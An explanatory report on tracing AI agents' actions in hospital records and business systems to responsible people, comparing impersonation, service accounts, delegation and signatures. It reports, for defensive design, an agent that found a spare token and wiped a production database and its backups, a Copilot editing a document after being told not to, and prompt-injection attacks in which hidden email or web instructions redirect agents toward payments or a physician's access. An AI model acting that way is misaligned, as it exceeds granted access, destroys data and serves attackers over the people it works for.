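# Tracing what AI agents do in hospital and business systems to the people responsible

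## Who did it, who asked for it and who answers for it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools, whereas a simple chatbot only writes text. An agent may book an appointment, change a customer's record or order a blood test. When many people share the system it works in, someone will eventually want to know where one of its actions came from. Attribution means using records to establish which agent acted, at whose request and on whose authority.

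The problem is easy to see in hospitals because so much of their work runs through one shared system, the electronic health record (EHR). Clinicians use it to read charts, write notes and place orders for drugs, tests and procedures. Pharmacists and nurses carry out orders from people they may not have spoken to that day, so they rely on the name attached. Those names were unreliable well before language models. Clinicians share logins, either by sharing passwords or by working in a session that a colleague left open, and they have colleagues enter orders for them. An agent that serves a whole ward adds another step between the person making a request and the entry in the chart.

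### From a request to a log entry

*Agentic AI in Healthcare* (2026), an article by Roberts and Kowalczyk for the EHR Association, the trade body of EHR vendors, describes how an agent works in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task, passes it to a person or stops. Given a referral for a colonoscopy, a text-writing assistant might draft a message to the patient. An agent could find the eligible patient, check the required information, make contact, offer times, book one and send the preparation instructions, involving staff only if it flags a problem. Roberts and Kowalczyk expect the most valuable early clinical uses to be tasks like these, such as handling referrals and insurers' approvals, rather than autonomous diagnosis. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list comparable work for business agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software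 and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST: managing calendars, writing policy documents, handling security information and deploying software.

Suppose a doctor types a request for a chest scan. The agent's software passes the text to the language model, along with a description of the available tools. If the model needs more information, such as the patient's kidney function, the software fetches it and runs the model again, sometimes several times. The model then produces a tool call, which is a structured instruction that names a function and fills in its values. Here the function creates an order, and the values specify the patient and the type of order. The software sends the call to the electronic health record (EHR).

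The call then goes through two checks: authentication, which confirms the identity of the user or program, and authorisation, which determines what that user or program may do. The call commonly carries an access token, a short-lived digital pass used for both checks. If the call passes, the EHR creates the order and adds a line to its audit log, a record of which account did what and when.

Authentication and authorisation checks were designed for people. CMS's *HIPAA Security Series* (2005), guidance from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, lists three ways for a person to prove identity: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a smart card; or a bodily trait, such as a fingerprint. For authorisation, it recommends giving users only the minimum information their job requires. Neither check is easy to apply to an agent, which has no fingerprint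 and whose job may change with every request. Booth and colleagues asked the public what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how an organisation can set minimum access when it cannot fully predict which actions the agent will need.

By the end of this chain, a person's request has become a program call. The log will include the person's name only if every link was built to pass it on.

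### Five roles behind one name

In an invented example, one agent serves a hospital ward and accepts messages from a resident (a doctor in training), an attending physician (the senior doctor in charge of the patients' care) and a nurse. On the morning round, the attending tells the agent to watch one patient's potassium and get it corrected if it falls. At 2.10 the next morning, the laboratory reports a low result, and the nurse writes to the agent, "Can you sort out the potassium in bed 12?" The resident used the agent earlier that night and left the ward computer without logging out. At 2.14, an order for intravenous potassium appears in the patient's chart.

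Potassium can stop the heart if it enters a vein too fast. A pharmacist doubts a potassium dose and wants to talk to whoever ordered it. She opens the order and finds one name, which could stand for any of five roles.

| Role | Meaning | In the potassium case |
|---|---|---|
| Account used | The identity under which the EHR received the call | The resident's login, or an account set up for the agent |
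| Actor | The person or program that carried out the step | The agent |
| Requester | The person whose instruction started this particular action | The nurse or the attending, depending on which message led to the order |
| Signer | The person who formally approves an action before it takes effect | The resident, the attending, or nobody yet |
| Owner | The person named as answerable for how the agent is set up and run | Perhaps a manager of clinical software who has never seen the patient |

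When a doctor logs in, types an order and signs it, one name is enough, because the doctor fills the first four roles and there is no agent that needs an owner. Even before agents, the roles were split between people when a nurse typed in an order that a doctor had given by telephone, but everyone involved could at least remember the call. With the ward agent, all five roles can belong to different people or programs, and some of those people may not know that the order exists.

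The requester is also not always the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. The nurse can ask for the potassium to be dealt with, but she may not have the authority to prescribe it. If the order was legitimate, its authority came from a doctor or from a hospital policy that a doctor approved, and a record of the nurse's message would not include either.

### Why a name does not settle responsibility

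Nobody can hold a person responsible for an agent's action without first connecting the two. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this connection "thin" identity, which ties every action an AI takes to some human principal. They compare it with the rules that require banks to know their customers, which link each transaction to an identifiable person so that investigators have a starting point. Without thin identity, the law might hold one agent's principal responsible for what another agent did.

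They caution that the law may or may not hold a person liable once the connection exists. Under their proposal, each legal entity run by AI systems would have a human owner, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted, but not merely for owning the agent. They also think human accountability will fall short as agents grow more independent, and they want the law to be able to penalize AI systems directly. To do that, the law would have to tell one AI actor from another, which they call "thick" identity. The pharmacist's problem is one of "thin" identity, which connects an agent to a person.

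Even if the record proved that the nurse's message led to the potassium order, she might not be at fault. She may have expected the agent to page the resident. She may not have known that it could place orders, in which case much of the blame would seem to lie with whoever gave it that power or failed to train the staff. If the dose was wrong because the laboratory result belonged to another patient, the inquiry would need to look into that error too. Legal and moral responsibility both depend heavily on what people knew, what they could have prevented and what their job required of them, and most of that is not in any log. Attribution shows the hospital whom to ask. It can also clear people, so the resident has a strong interest in a record showing that the order was not hers.

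Sometimes the gap is there by design. Roberts and Kowalczyk imagine an agent that submits requests for an insurer's approval so that staff don't have to review each one. If the insurer denies a request a week later, it is unclear who is responsible. A perfect record would show that nobody reviewed the request, but the hospital would still have to decide who should have reviewed it.

### What an audit log can and cannot prove

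An intact audit log is good evidence of events inside the system. An investigator can use it to establish that the EHR accepted a call under a particular account at 2.14, created a potassium order and attached it to the chart for bed 12. She can also put events in sequence and see which accounts opened the chart beforehand. This assumes the clocks were right and nobody could alter the entries afterwards.

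Linking an account's activity to a person is an inference. CMS explains that a unique identifier lets an organisation track a user's activity while that user is logged in, and hold the user accountable for it. This works only if the person at the keyboard is the one who logged in. If someone else uses a session left open, the inference is wrong and nothing in the record shows it. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal to revise the federal rules, that failing to log users off automatically impedes an investigation, because the unauthorised access would appear to come from an authorised user. An agent that used the resident's open session would produce the same entry as the resident.

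Ordinary logs omit other facts entirely. The entry for a new order may not include the message that prompted it, and the entry for a signature is not evidence that the signer read what was on the screen. The agent's software can keep its own record of messages and tool calls, which helps if an investigator can match its entries to those in the EHR. Any reasons the agent records are text that a model generated, and may not describe the true cause of the action.

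Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that logs matter more for agents than they did for people, because agents act faster than anyone can watch and supervisors have to rely on the record. They want logs to connect single entries, which show who touched which chart and when, into a sequence. It is less clear how to build a log that would stand up in a dispute. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a form that resists tampering, and how to tie each action to a human authorisation so firmly that nobody can later deny it. Their draft, open for comment until April 2026, does not answer these questions.

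### What US law requires

In the United States, the main federal rule on these records is the Security Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It binds hospitals, other health care organisations and the contractors that handle patient data for them. The current text, *Technical safeguards* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires them to "assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity". This is required in all cases, whereas automatic logoff is "addressable", so an organisation must adopt it where it is a reasonable and appropriate safeguard. The audit-controls standard requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient information, and another standard requires procedures to verify the identity of whoever seeks access.

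CMS points out that the rule does not specify what data the audit controls must gather or how often organisations must review the reports; each organisation decides both based on its own risks. So the rule does not expressly require organisations to record who requested an action. The technical safeguards also do not spell out how to identify an agent. They limit access to "persons or software programs" with access rights, but the clause on unique identifiers covers only users, and it does not easily fit a program that acts for three people in one night.

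The revision that HHS proposed in January 2025 would partly fill the gap. Organisations would have to give a unique identifier to each user and each "technology asset", which includes software programs, according to the explanatory text. They would also have to record all activity in the relevant systems in real time, and automatic logoff would become mandatory. On a natural reading, the ward agent would need its own identifier, but the hospital would still have no express duty to record that the nurse had made the request.

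None of this is law yet. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal. In July 2026 the department moved the projected date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and changed its status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). On 4 November the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) still treated a final rule and a new proposal as equally possible next steps. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a federal review of 3 December 2026, covers a new HIPAA rule, but that rule changes the Privacy Rule, a separate regulation. For now, hospitals deploying agents work under the existing Security Rule, which dates from 2003 and was amended in 2013.

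### Four designs and four questions

A hospital or business can give an agent an identity in four main ways:

- The agent works under the user's own login, so that the EHR sees only that person, which is called impersonation.
- The agent has a service account, one that belongs to a program and not to a person, and the organisation names an owner who answers for it.
- The agent acts by delegation, remaining visible as a separate actor, and every entry records both the agent and the person it acts for.
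- The agent prepares the order, which has no effect until a licensed person signs it.

A hospital can combine some of these, for instance by adding a signature to any of the other three. Which of them deserves trust depends on four factual questions.

Impersonation depends entirely on people using only their own logins. Delegation has the same weakness if the agent takes the person's name from whoever happens to be logged in. It also matters what happens when the record names the wrong person, and how hard it is for that person to get it corrected. A service account avoids naming the wrong clinician because it doesn't name one at all, but the pharmacist then has to ring the account's owner, who may know nothing about bed 12.

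Delegation can be hard to trace on a shared ward, where one agent serves many people. If the attending gives an instruction in the morning and a nurse sends a message about the same order at night, can the agent tell whose request it is carrying out? If the hospital relies on a doctor's approval instead, is a signature enough to show that someone made a decision and didn't just click?

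## The agent works under the user's own login

Impersonation is usually the quickest of the four designs to set up. A hospital already has an account for each clinician, with set permissions and a log of its activity. If an agent works under a clinician's login, the hospital can keep using all of these, and the EHR doesn't have to be changed to recognise agents. Agents with a clinician's access already seem to be common. Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, reports a survey for the identity-software vendor Imprivata in which 35% of organisations ran clinical agents under "delegated clinical identity", a phrase that could cover both this design and delegation.

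### The case for borrowing a login

The best argument for this design is that it lets the database apply each employee's own access limits. Chukwudozie (2026), in *Securing A Multi-Agent AI Solution Focused on User Context*, a post on Microsoft's Azure Architecture Blog, points out that many agents reach a company's database through one shared service account. The company may have hidden some rows or masked certain columns from some employees, but the database applies those rules to whichever account sends the query. If that is the agent's account, an employee may be able to get hidden data by asking the agent for it. When the agent sends the query under the employee's own identity, the database refuses it, as it would if the employee had typed it.

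In a hospital, likewise, a billing clerk who cannot open psychiatric notes could not open them through an agent either. When a nurse changes wards, the hospital updates one account and the agent's access changes too, so there is no second set of permissions to keep up to date. Each action also carries the name of someone the pharmacist can call, and people who know their names will appear on an agent's work have a reason to monitor it.

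The agent's access is limited only by the user's own, which may be very wide. Zitadel's *AI Agent Identity*, an article by the head of a company that sells identity software, gives the example of an employee who connects an agent to the company's Google Drive. The job may involve three folders, but the agent can usually read everything the employee can, including forgotten folders that a colleague shared years ago. A doctor's access to patient records can be just as broad. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Health care's emerging risk* that experts also worry an outsider could take over a physician's agent by feeding it hidden instructions. The intruder would then have the physician's access, and the log would show the physician's name.

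### Password, open session or token

An agent can act as a user in three ways, and they leave different traces in the receiving system.

The crudest way is for the clinician to give the agent her username and password. The agent's software enters them, and the EHR opens a new session in her name. The log may show an unfamiliar computer or network address, which a suspicious investigator could follow up, but otherwise the session looks like hers. The agent can do whatever she can do for as long as the password works, and she cannot cut it off without changing her own password. If the hospital also requires a fingerprint or a code from her phone, she has to help the agent pass that check. In a similar arrangement, which Zitadel describes as the most common in practice, someone pastes a personal access token, a key that a system issues to a user for use in programs, into the agent's settings.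 The key often opens everything that person can reach, and the log records the agent's actions as a human's.

An agent can also use a browser in which the clinician has already logged in. At login, a website typically gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with each request so that the site can match the request to the session. Any program that controls the browser can therefore act within the clinician's session. The agent's model receives a screenshot and replies with an instruction, such as where to click or what to type. Software carries out the instruction and returns a new screenshot. OpenAI offers developers tools for operating a browser or desktop this way.

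Agents that work through the screen reached hospitals' ordinary software in 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of getting an insurer's approval for an MRI scan, which now requires staff to find the details in the patient's record and retype them in the insurer's portal. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, explains that these agents are meant for places where APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data directly, are inadequate. OpenAI lets organisations configure approvals and record audit logs on its side, but the EHR keeps a separate log. If the agent is working in a clinician's open session, the EHR receives the same kinds of requests that her mouse and keyboard would produce, and no second login marks where she stopped and the agent began.

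Website operators also have trouble telling agents from people. Many browsing agents run in browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, so the text that identifies the browser's type and version looks ordinary. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes these agents as indistinguishable from humans by that text and their network address. Finer details, such as screen resolution, sometimes help. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that the most common resolution was 2560 by 1440 for human visits and 1080 by 600 for one version of a web-crawling tool. But an agent working on the clinician's own computer would probably share her screen size and cookie.

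Developers could make their agents identifiable to websites, but few do. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only seven had published, stable browser descriptions and address ranges that a website could use to recognise them. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where a request came from. Signing would help a hospital only if its EHR checked the signatures and kept the results.

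An agent that uses an access token never needs the clinician's password. The agent's software sends her to the EHR's own login page, where she signs in and approves the connection. The EHR then issues the software a token for her account, usually under a standard called OAuth. The token identifies her account in each call the software makes. It can allow less than her full access, and the hospital can cancel it without locking her out. Because the calls come through an API rather than the ordering screen, the EHR can distinguish them from what she enters herself. An investigator can do this later only if the EHR recorded which route each entry came through.

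### The Epic plugin

Epic makes an electronic health record (EHR) system that many large US hospitals use. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced a connection between Epic's EHR and ChatGPT, with HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital among the launch partners (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes how a hospital sets up the plugin. The hospital's Epic team finds OpenAI's application by its client ID and enables it. OpenAI supplies one ID for testing and another for live records. An administrator then publishes the plugin to chosen groups of staff. Each clinician must still sign in with her own Epic account on the hospital's Epic login page before the plugin can open any charts for her.

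Once connected, she can ask for a patient's recent history or what has changed since the last visit. The plugin can retrieve notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results that she already has permission to see, but it cannot get around a restriction on a chart. It is read-only for now, so it cannot change records, message patients or place orders such as the potassium order.

Reading records can get people into trouble too, since hospitals use audit logs to investigate staff who open charts without good reason. The plugin may fetch several documents to answer one question, including some that the clinician never looks at. If Epic's log records only her name, it could appear that she read them all.

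OpenAI lists audit logs among the controls in its healthcare product, but its setup instructions do not cover what Epic's own log records about a call from the plugin. A hospital's Epic team could find out fairly easily by opening a test chart once by hand and once through the plugin, then comparing the two log entries. They could do this while testing the connection on synthetic records, which OpenAI already tells customers to do before going live.

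### Microsoft's pattern for a database

Chukwudozie's team built its system for a business customer whose staff question a database in plain English. An employee signs in to a chat program through Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, and the program receives a token. The token's audience, meaning the system that is supposed to accept it, is the chat program, so the program can't use it to open the database. The program instead exchanges the token with Entra ID for a second one, which is meant for the data platform Databricks and still carries the employee's identity. Databricks then applies the permissions the company has set for that employee. Microsoft calls this the On-Behalf-Of flow, and the Databricks permission the program needs is named "user_impersonation".

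The chain breaks easily. By default, the chat software requested tokens for a different Microsoft service, which didn't work in the exchange, so the team had to write its own login component. The software also creates a separate database agent for each user, because if it reused one agent, one employee's query could run with another's token.

One agent in this system, Genie, only answers questions, but another can update or delete records within the employee's permissions. It stops for human approval before running a destructive command. A language model judges which commands are destructive, so a destructive command that it misjudged could presumably run without approval.

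According to Chukwudozie, the audit trail shows the actual user behind each query, and the agent never has more access than that user. The claim about access is convincing for the database but less certain for the rest of the system, because all users share one memory agent without separate logins. If the memory agent kept the results of one employee's query, it might show them to a colleague who doesn't have permission to see them in the database.

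### Can the log separate the person from the agent?

Chukwudozie considers it an achievement that the audit trail names the user. Zitadel calls a log that names the user when an agent acted "a lie". Zitadel sells software for a competing design, but its objection is a good one. If the agent misreads a request, the user gets the blame and cannot use the log to show otherwise. A user can also blame the agent for her own mistake, and the log cannot disprove it. The hospital also cannot easily count how many of the agent's orders were wrong, because they are mixed in with everyone else's.

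Defenders of the design can reply that an OAuth token can identify the application as well as the user, in a field called client_id or azp. If the EHR logged that field, the pharmacist would see that the potassium order came through the ward agent's software under the resident's account. She would know to ask about the agent, and the resident would have some evidence that she had not typed the order herself. With the agent visible in the log, the design would have moved some way towards delegation.

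The reply works only for tokens, because an agent that uses a password or an open session gives the EHR no application identifier. Even with a token, the identifier belongs to an application, which may be running many agents at once. The IDs for the Epic plugin belong to OpenAI's app, and the plugin works in both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If hundreds of clinicians in a hospital used the plugin on the same morning, they would all share the application's ID. Adding the user and the time would narrow the search, but would not show which conversation led to the call or what the person had asked for. It would help if the hospital registered each ward's agent as its own application, but three people instructing the same agent would still share an identifier.

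The identifier may well be missing from the log, too. Zitadel says most receiving systems never record it, but gives no figures. US law lets each organisation decide whether to record it, so a hospital has to check its own EHR's log entries to find out.

If the EHR records only the user, Zitadel recommends recording the agent in a system the organisation controls, such as a gateway that all the agent's calls pass through. An investigator can then match the gateway's records to the EHR's, ideally by an identifier that appears in both. Without one, she has to match them by user and time, which is unreliable if the resident was also working in the same chart at 2.14.

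### The note-taker at the Ontario rounds

A 2024 incident at an Ontario hospital is a useful test of the promise that an agent can do no more than its user. The fullest account is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the unnamed hospital that sets out what the hospital had reported.

On 23 September 2024, physicians there met by video for hepatology rounds, where they discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. The account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address in the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser had never taken him off the invitation, so the rounds stayed in his personal calendar.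 When he installed Otter on his own device that September, the tool used the meeting link in the calendar to join.

Afterwards the tool emailed the 65 people on the invitation a summary and access to the transcript, which is how the hospital found out. The transcript covered seven patients and included names, diagnoses and treatment. Fifty-three recipients confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office replied that the hospital should have asked Otter directly. It also recommended that the hospital audit how it ends access when staff leave, and use a virtual lobby for meetings about patients so that the host has to admit each participant.

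Otter needed only a meeting link, which is a weaker check than a password or token, and did not log in to the EHR. It had no more access than the physician, but even that access caused trouble. Scassa observes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the physician's agent attended rounds he had stopped attending. His leftover invitation had apparently done no harm for fifteen months because he did not use it. People leave much of their access unused, so permissions that look safe for them may not be safe for an agent that uses whatever it finds. The case also weakens the argument that closing one account shuts out the agent too. According to Scassa, the hospital had deactivated the physician's work email, but the invitation was going to his personal address.

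The hospital connected the recording to a person, which was easier because the Otter account had a single holder. But Otter can join meetings, transcribe them and send out summaries without its user doing anything at the time. The commissioner's office describes the recording as inadvertent, and its letter contains no indication that the physician asked for that meeting to be recorded. He was the agent's principal, since it acted through his account and calendar, but perhaps no one requested this recording.

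### The entry for bed 12

The ward agent takes messages from three people, so the log depends on whose login it borrows. Suppose it works in the browser session that the resident left open. The EHR would record something like this:

```
02:14 | user: resident | action: create order | item: potassium, IV
      | patient: bed 12 | device: ward computer
```

Anyone reading this entry would conclude that the resident ordered the potassium. It doesn't mention the nurse, the attending or the agent. If the agent had used the resident's password, the log would also show a new login in her name shortly before 2.14. If it had used a token for her account, the entry might include the application's ID.

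The nurse has also obtained something her own login might not have allowed. The agent stayed within the resident's permissions, but the nurse made the request. Having an agent work under a user's login protects the hospital only if that user is the person making the request.

Microsoft's pattern would avoid this by giving the agent a token for the nurse when the nurse writes to it. In a hospital where nurses cannot prescribe, the entry would then be quite different:

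```
02:14 | user: nurse | action: create order | item: potassium, IV
      | patient: bed 12 | result: refused, no prescribing rights
```

This case shows the design at its best, because the right person is in the log, the EHR has enforced the hospital's rule, and the nurse knows she has to page a doctor. However, the attending had already told the agent to get the potassium corrected if it fell. To carry out that instruction overnight, the agent would need the attending's token to keep working long after the morning round. It would then hold tokens for two people, and its software would have to choose between them when the nurse's message arrived. If it chose the attending's, the order would go through, and the pharmacist would phone a doctor who had never seen the laboratory result.

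## The agent has its own account and a named owner

If the ward agent has its own account, it no longer needs to use the attending's token or the nurse's. The potassium order goes into the chart under the agent's name, and the hospital keeps a separate record of the person responsible for the agent. In much the same way, IT departments have long run backups and other automatic jobs through service accounts.

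### The case for a separate account

The main advantage of this design is that it keeps clinicians' names off work they didn't do. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) rates a service account as poor for attribution and a person's credentials as worse. With a separate account, the resident who left her session open would have nothing to explain. The hospital could also count the agent's orders and find out how many were wrong.

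The hospital can also give the agent fewer rights than its users have. A ward agent may need only the charts for the beds it covers, even if the doctors using it may need to open any chart in an emergency. If the agent starts placing strange orders, an administrator can disable its account without locking a doctor out of the EHR.

A separate account also suits work that outlasts a shift. The attending wanted the potassium watched overnight, and an agent with its own account can do that without holding the attending's token until morning. It can also keep working if the attending leaves the hospital. Microsoft's *Dual-Track Agent Identity* (2026), a draft that records a debate among the company's staff, recommends borrowed tokens for quick tasks and separate accounts for agents that run for a long time or need their own audit trail.

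The same staff agreed that an agent that borrows a person's token should communicate only with that person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), by South and colleagues, illustrates the risk with a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it may pass the figures on to colleagues who have no right to see them. Three people write to the ward agent, so under Microsoft's rule it would need its own account.

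A separate account limits only what the agent does through that account. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) describes how a coding agent, Cursor, wiped the production database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, in April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the volume-level backups. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential, and it found another token with enough permissions to continue. Auth0, which sells identity software, presents the case as an argument for giving agents their own identities. But a narrow account would not have saved the database if the agent could still use that token, so a hospital would also have to keep other credentials out of its agent's reach.

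### The life of an agent account at Microsoft

Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, has a type of account built for AI agents. A developer or administrator starts with a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, and uses it to create an agent identity for each agent. The identity is enough for an agent that only exchanges data with other programs. An agent that needs a mailbox, a place in a team chat, or access to a system that accepts only users can also have an "agent's user account", or agent user. Each agent user belongs permanently to a single agent identity, and an identity can have only one agent user.

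An agent user has no password. Microsoft's *Entra Agent Users* describes the three exchanges its software uses to log in. The software first proves that it belongs to the blueprint and receives a token. It uses that token to get a second one for the agent identity, then presents both to get a third for the user account. The third token carries a label that makes other Microsoft services treat the agent as a user. Nobody can borrow this account by sitting down at an open session, as someone could with the resident's, but anyone with access to the agent can still send it a message. According to Microsoft's FAQ, agent identities can't use Entra's login pages, so if the EHR relied on those, the ward agent would have to connect through an API.

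Every agent identity must also have at least one sponsor, the person accountable for its purpose and for decisions about its access. The sponsor is the named owner in this design. Microsoft uses "owner" for the technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials, which is an optional role. A sponsor can disable the agent but can't change its settings. A group can also be a sponsor, and every member then has the sponsor's powers. If someone creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that person the sponsor.

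A new agent user has roughly the access of a guest, and it can never hold a privileged administrator role. It can get further rights through an access package, a bundle of permissions with an end date. In Microsoft Entra, the agent or its sponsor can request a package, or an administrator can assign one directly. The organisation can require up to three stages of approval for a request. Shortly before the package expires, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can ask for an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. This is a sensible default because forgotten permissions lapse, but the grant that lets an agent identity act through its user account lasts until someone revokes it.

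An administrator can disable one agent, every agent made from a blueprint, or all the agents in the organisation. Microsoft says that if a sponsor leaves, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager. An organisation can set up workflows that email the manager and any other sponsors about the change. Without them, Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns, the transfer happens without notice, so a manager could become answerable for an agent without knowing it exists. After an administrator deletes the agent identity, the agent user can no longer log in, but it stays in the directory until someone removes it by hand.

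Many organisations take less care than this process requires. Microsoft (2026) describes ten mistakes it repeatedly sees with Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little code, but doesn't say how common each one is. Some agents keep running after their owners have left, and some stay available although nobody has used them for weeks. Others run on the login of the employee who built them, which gives every user that employee's permissions.

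### Three ways to lose the person behind an agent

An investigator may know exactly which agent acted and still not find anyone who answers for it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this a principal attribution failure. Their report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government's industry department, gives three ways it can happen:

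- **Shared credentials.** The agent acts through a service account that several principals share, or that has no link to any principal. On the ward, the agent and a bed-booking program might both use an account called "clinical-service".
- **Multi-user agents.** The agent serves several principals, but the organisation's records don't show which of them each task was for.
- **A gap in the identity system.** The agent has its own identity, but nothing connects that identity to an accountable person.

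Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a lasting ID tied to a named owner who oversees the agent's setup and behaviour. They also want organisations to manage agents in the same identity system as their staff, with stated permissions. Agents should not run on shared credentials or on the credentials of the person they work for, which would rule out impersonation.

Some of their other controls are for identifying which agent caused an outcome. The organisation should log each agent's actions, the messages it passes on and its intermediate results, and give each running copy of an agent its own ID. It should also decide in advance which roles are accountable, so it doesn't have to find a single culprit afterwards.

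Reid and colleagues regard all three failures as gaps in control that mature standards can already close. Their view is convincing for shared credentials and missing links to people, but less so for multi-user agents. Microsoft's design deals with the first two if the organisation gives each agent its own identity and keeps the record of sponsors up to date. With a multi-user agent, an ID tied to an owner shows who runs the agent but not which user requested a particular action. The message log would help if it recorded who sent each message and linked the message to the action that followed.

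### The owner did not ask for the potassium

Suppose the hospital has given the ward agent's account the right to order drugs, and the order needs no signature. The EHR would record something like this:

```
02:14 | user: ward-agent | action: create order | item: potassium, IV
      | patient: bed 12 | account type: agent
```

A log may not show whether an account belongs to an agent or a person. Even Entra's own audit log lists an agent user's activity as a user's, according to Microsoft's FAQ. In its guide to the log, Microsoft tells investigators to check the agentType field, which marks the account as an agent's. The EHR keeps its own log and may store only the account name, so the hospital should choose a name that nobody could mistake for a person's.

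The pharmacist can see that the resident didn't place the order. She looks up the account and finds its owner, the manager of clinical software, who is asleep. If she wakes him, he can switch the agent off and tell her what it has permission to do, but not why the patient in bed 12 needs potassium or whether the dose is right.

The agent's owner would be the right person to ask why it could order intravenous potassium at all. But his name is attached to everything the agent does, for any user. If ten people can write to the agent, knowing its owner doesn't help identify which of them made a request. Auth0 makes the same complaint about ordinary service accounts, that a log entry with the account's name contains "almost no information at all".

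### Ten people and one agent

The nurse can't order drugs, but she sent the agent a message and an order appeared. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide rights uses them for someone who lacks them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines it by four conditions:

1. The user does not have a certain right.
2. The deputy, which is the program, does have it.
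3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. As a consequence, the deputy exercises the right.

The classic example involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, which also contained the system's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output. One user who had no permission to change the billing file entered its name, and the compiler overwrote it.

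The problem grows with the number of different jobs an agent serves. Suppose ten people share the ward agent, and between them they have six rights: seeing the bed list, reading notes, recording observations, ordering drugs, verifying drug orders and editing billing codes. To be useful to everyone, the agent holds all six.

| Staff | Rights each person has alone | Rights each person gains through the agent |
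|---|---|---|
| 1 attending | 4: bed list, notes, observations, ordering | 2 |
| 2 residents | 4: bed list, notes, observations, ordering | 2 |
| 5 nurses | 3: bed list, notes, observations | 3 |
| 1 pharmacist | 3: bed list, notes, verifying | 3 |
| 1 clerk | 2: bed list, billing | 4 |

The hospital has granted these ten people 32 rights, counting each person's separately. Through the agent they have 60, which is 28 more than the hospital meant to give. Only three of them can order drugs on their own, but all ten can do it through the agent. If the agent held just the rights that all ten share, it could only show the bed list. All ten also gain any new right the agent is given. If a psychiatrist joins the ward and the hospital lets the agent open psychiatric notes for her, the clerk can use it to see them too.

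Some of these combinations defeat a safety check. A pharmacist normally verifies a doctor's order before the pharmacy releases the drug, and nobody in the table can both order a drug and verify the order. But any of the ten could have the agent do both, and both log entries would carry the agent's name.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it, so the agent's rights alone don't show whether it did anything wrong. The agent was doing its job if it ordered the potassium because of the attending's instruction that morning. If it acted on the nurse's message alone, it placed an order for her that she had no right to place herself. The EHR can't distinguish the two cases, because either way it receives a valid call from an account that may order drugs.

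Someone who doesn't work on the ward may be able to use the agent's rights. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces an attack on an agent that a user has asked to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a hidden instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment system accepts the request. A ward agent that read messages from patients could be vulnerable to the same attack.

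The hospital could instruct the agent to refuse requests that go beyond the sender's own rights. Microsoft's staff decided not to rely on such instructions, because language models lose track of them in long conversations. One employee had seen Copilot, the company's assistant, edit a document after she told it not to.

### One account per team, or per task

Defenders of the design can reply that the problem is sharing one account so widely. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a maximum set of rights for each department's agents. For instance, an engineering agent can be given a credential for reading a database, but a legal agent cannot. An agent that belongs to no department gets its own maximum, attached to its service identity.

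On the ward, this could mean one agent for the three doctors, one for the five nurses, and one each for the pharmacist and the clerk. Each agent would hold only the rights that all its users already have, so the 28 extra rights would disappear. The pharmacist would also have fewer people to ask about an order, because only the doctors' agent could place one. This is probably the most practical fix for most hospitals, although real staff in the same job often have slightly different rights.

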